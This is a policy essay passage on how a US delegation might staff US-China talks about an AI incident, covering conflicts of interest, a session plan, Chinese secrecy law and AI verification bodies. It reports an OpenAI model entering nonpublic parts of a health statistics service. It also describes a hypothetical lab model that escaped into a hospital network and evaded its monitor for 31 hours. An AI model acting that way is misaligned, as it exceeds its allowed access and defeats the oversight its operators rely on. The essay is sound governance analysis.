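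A milder version has already occurred in a friendly country. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A misreading could be more dangerous with China. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that the United States and China have no common understanding of how to respond to an incident, so one of them might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

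The American delegation does not want to rely on lab B's account of its own accident. It asks for an engineer from lab B's rival, lab A, who designs systems that monitor AI models. She is a US citizen, has no clearance and owns $2 million of lab A's shares.

### Three ways to use her

| | Company adviser | Temporary official | Expert outside the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she signs | A nondisclosure agreement; lab A signs a release | Appointment papers, a financial disclosure report and, for classified access, SF 312 | A nondisclosure agreement that also covers the questions |
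| What she may read | The Chinese log and unclassified briefing papers | The same, plus classified papers if she gets temporary access | Written questions and an extract from the log |
| When she must leave | Before anyone discusses lab B's secrets or the US fallback position | Whenever the discussion would affect lab A's finances | She never enters |
| Whether she may answer a Chinese official | Only to explain a technical point, at the head of the delegation's request | Yes, within her instructions | No |
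| What she may tell lab A | The dates of her trip and anything the governments publish | The same | That she gave advice, if officials agree |

As a company adviser, she could lawfully read the log while openly working for lab A. She would probably be biased against lab B. If a basic flaw in lab B's design and an unlucky combination of settings explained the log equally well, she might sincerely conclude that the design was at fault. Officials could ask her to cite the log lines that support each conclusion, then have a government evaluator check them.

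A Chinese official might also ask her whether lab A's models could do the same thing. An honest answer might reveal lab A's secrets or require an export license, so she should leave the reply to the head of the delegation.

Making her a temporary official would raise the harder legal question of whether the conflict-of-interest law applied. That law would count lab A's interests as hers even if she sold her shares, and it would apply if the accident at lab B had a direct and predictable effect on lab A. Government lawyers might conclude that determining whether a person had typed the model's commands would have no such effect, but they might see one if the session could lead lab B's customers to switch to lab A.

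Even if the lawyers let her discuss the accident, she would have to stop when the subject became a rule for all labs. Suppose she says, "The monitor missed the model for 31 hours, so the reporting deadline should start with the monitor's first alert." In the first half of the sentence she explains the log, but in the second she recommends a rule that would affect her employer. Because she would also be speaking with a government title, Chinese officials could record that the United States had accepted their evidence if she said the log looked genuine.

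Keeping her outside the room avoids most of these problems but may make her advice worse. A Chinese official might mention that the hospital had switched off a login check for maintenance that week. Unless someone in the room realized that the remark mattered and told her, the engineer, who has seen only an extract, might report that the model had defeated the check.

On these facts, the delegation should probably send an evaluator from the government's AI testing center into the session instead of her. If the center cannot spare anyone who understands monitoring systems, there is a much stronger case for letting her attend part of it.

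### Changing one fact at a time

**She works for lab B.** She may know why the model escaped, and lab B can let her explain its secrets to American officials. But she has a reason to play down the accident, particularly if she designed the safeguard that failed. As a temporary official, she would almost certainly have to stay out of the matter. As a company adviser, she could brief the delegation beforehand and wait outside. She should not answer Chinese officials herself, because the hospital might use a careless guess in a lawsuit against lab B.

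Officials should let her tell her employer more than lab A's engineer could tell hers. If she learns from the Chinese log about a flaw still in lab B's model, keeping that information from lab B would leave other hospitals exposed. The two governments could agree on a short technical description for her to take back that leaves out the rest of the discussion.

**She has left the industry.** Suppose she left lab A two years ago, sold her shares and became a professor with no consulting work for AI companies. She could now serve as a temporary official, stay for the discussion of reporting rules and speak for the United States. She would also have a stronger case under the courts' test for access to a rival's secrets, which depends on whether a person helps make competitive decisions. However, her knowledge of monitoring systems would be two years old, and she would still have to keep lab A's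 methods secret. If she started discussing a job at a lab during the talks, she would again have a conflict of interest.

If she still worked for lab A but were a Canadian rather than a US citizen, she could not get a full clearance, and federal hiring rules would make a temporary appointment difficult. She could still examine an unclassified extract from outside the room. The export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens, but if she were in the United States on a work visa, officials might need a license to show her controlled details of lab B's technology.

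A Chinese citizen would face other risks. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence work, and officials could put pressure on her relatives. If she attended a session in Shenzhen, she might also be unable to return to California. In September 2026 China introduced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. This risk would be a good reason to consult her only in the United States, even if she were the best person available.

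### A plan for the session

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, as EconoTimes notes, so the delegation would have to write most of its own procedure. With three weeks to prepare, it could combine safeguards that courts, trade committees and arms control commissions already use.

**Separate meetings with each lab.** In the first week, officials and a government evaluator would ask lab B for its internal logs and its account of the accident. They would then show lab A's engineer an extract without lab B's name or design details, though she might guess whose model it was. Separate meetings would protect lab B's secrets and keep the two competitors from discussing their plans. But officials would have to relay questions between the labs and might garble them, and the engineer could not challenge a weak explanation directly. Lab B might also refuse to cooperate,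 leaving the delegation with little besides the Chinese log.

**Pre-cleared questions.** In the second week, the two delegations would exchange a short list of technical questions, such as when the model first entered the network and which commands it ran there. For each answer, the American side would check classification, lab B's permission and the export rules. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a similar limited exchange of technical information as a starting point for cooperation. Chinese officials would learn from the list what the Americans did not know, and would have time to rehearse. Unexpected follow-up questions, which might be the most revealing, would have to wait for a break or a written reply.

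In a **government-only part** in the morning, officials would discuss responsibility for the break-in and any new reporting rule. Technical questions would follow in the afternoon, and the engineer would attend only then, if the head of the delegation decided she had to be in the room. The danger is that diplomats would agree in the morning to wording that an engineer could have told them was unworkable. They could keep that wording provisional until the evening, but they might have to make a concession to reopen it.

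**The engineer would keep no personal notes.** An official would write the record, and she would hand back her numbered note sheets before leaving. Her phone and laptop would stay outside. These rules would prevent her from taking home a diagram of lab B's monitor, though she might remember the main idea. They would also make her less useful later. If the Treasury called in May to ask what she had meant by "a partial failure", she would have to visit a government building to check.

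**A log of disclosures.** An official would record each confidential fact that the delegation gave the engineer or the Chinese side, when it was disclosed, and who approved it. One entry might read: "2:40 p.m. Told lab A's engineer that the monitor missed 31 hours of activity. Lab B approved." If lab A later released a similar monitor, lab B could ask the government to check what the engineer had heard. Keeping the log would occupy one member of a small delegation all day. It would also put the session's most sensitive facts in one file, which would be valuable to a spy and which a court might order the government to produce in a lawsuit between the labs.

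**A period away from related work** would probably be the most expensive safeguard, because the engineer works only on monitoring systems. If lab A paid her $600,000 a year, a six-month break would mean paying her $300,000 for work it needed less. The lab might refuse to send her or offer someone more junior. If she stayed outside the room and saw only a short extract, a month away from one project might be enough.

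This plan is for a scheduled meeting, not for an emergency in which the model is still inside the hospital's network.

### What the Chinese side might do

Chinese officials might object to lab A's engineer even if she never spoke, because she would learn more from a Chinese log than most diplomats would. If she worked for Anthropic, they might also see her as representing an accuser, because in July 2026 the US government accused the Chinese lab Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models.

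That month, members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited China on the first trip of its kind in seven years. They met officials, academics and business representatives, but some of China's leading technology companies refused to meet them. In *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, Razdan (2026) reports that the commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called this "itself a data point", and that analysts said it reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. But the commission was gathering material for a report on China's military and technology, so the refusals are weak evidence of what the same companies would do if their own government invited them to a session.

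Chinese executives have a more comfortable role on state visits. Shortly before Xi's trip to Washington in September 2026, The Star reported that sources expected technology, electric car and aerospace executives to join him, though the plans were perhaps "more about optics" (*Tech, EV and aerospace executives likely to join Xi’s US trip*, 2026). The headline describes this as mirroring Trump's team. On the American side, Gold (2026), in *AI titans to attend Xi White House dinner*, reported discussions about a White House meeting with AI chief executives that same week. Neither report establishes that company staff from either country joined the closed talks.

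Beijing has also restricted foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. In September, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the spouses and children of some executives now needed permission to travel too, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). A Chinese engineer at a session in New York would therefore probably be there with government approval, and would have strong reasons to stick to the agreed answers.

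China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, would give that engineer further reason for caution. It covers science and technology as well as diplomacy, and illegally giving state secrets to foreigners can bring life imprisonment. People who handle state secrets need approval to go abroad. After they leave such a post, the law restricts their new jobs and foreign travel for a period. The American delegation would have to write a similar restriction into a contract with lab A.

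The law's list of state secrets also includes matters that China has promised a foreign party to keep confidential. In principle, this could protect an American lab's account of its accident. But Chinese officials would have to classify the account and then choose to enforce the law against a Chinese company, so Lab B would be unwise to depend on this protection.

If the Americans brought lab A's engineer, Beijing might respond by bringing one from a Chinese competitor. That engineer could explain Chinese logs, but would also hear how lab B's safeguards had failed. The two governments could allow one company expert each, for the technical part only, and exchange names and employers a week beforehand. Each side could then object early enough for the other to find a replacement. But both intelligence services would also have a week to study the experts.

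### Proposals for staffing AI verification bodies

A delegation can borrow an engineer for a one-day session, but a commission that checked AI companies' compliance for years would need permanent staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead such a commission (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

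Under the draft, nobody could train a model with more than a set amount of computing power without written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, and the body's staff would examine sensitive data under supervision, with a record of their access. The two governments could also place auditors inside high-risk organizations and interview researchers, with the researcher's own government watching for misconduct.

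These rules resemble the ban on notes and the log of disclosures in the session plan. They would stop an inspector from copying a file but not from remembering a training method. The article that sets up the technical body has no rule on whether the body may hire people from AI companies, or where its staff may work afterwards. The draft also allows the body to monitor the jobs of people who used to do restricted research, so the professor who had left lab A might be subject to monitoring even if she were a good candidate for inspector.

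The current US government would probably not accept a body with these powers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that verifiers could use company engineers as witnesses, because engineers who worked on a model could notice if their employer had lied about the model's origin or test results. This role suits lab B's engineer better than advising the delegation, because a witness can be useful without being neutral. But Baker and colleagues warn that paying whistleblowers could encourage false accusations.

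Several US states have begun to set rules for independent organizations that test AI. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the labs' staff and contractors. Evaluators and lab employees often share friends and ideas about which risks matter, so even an evaluator with no financial interest might overlook the same problems as the lab.

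Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should not assess a company if they or their immediate family hold shares in it. That rule would let lab A's engineer evaluate lab B, because her $2 million is in a competitor of lab B. A verification body that borrowed staff from the industry would need a wider rule, closer to the federal conflict-of-interest law. The paper also proposes that a separate fund collect money from companies, then choose and pay the evaluators, so that no lab could pick a lenient one.

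In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access to their models before release, with privileges similar to employees'. If lab B had made the same promise, its outside evaluator might suit the delegation better than anyone from lab A, because they could know lab B's model without working for a competitor. The Treasury would first have to find out who paid the evaluator and whether lab B could end the arrangement or block the findings. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun.

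The Treasury would also have to judge the evaluator's competence itself, because no agreed criteria or institutions exist yet for certifying AI evaluators. California passed a law in September 2026 for designating independent verification organizations, but it does not require labs to use them. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large AI developers, but only from 2028, too late for the session about the hospital.
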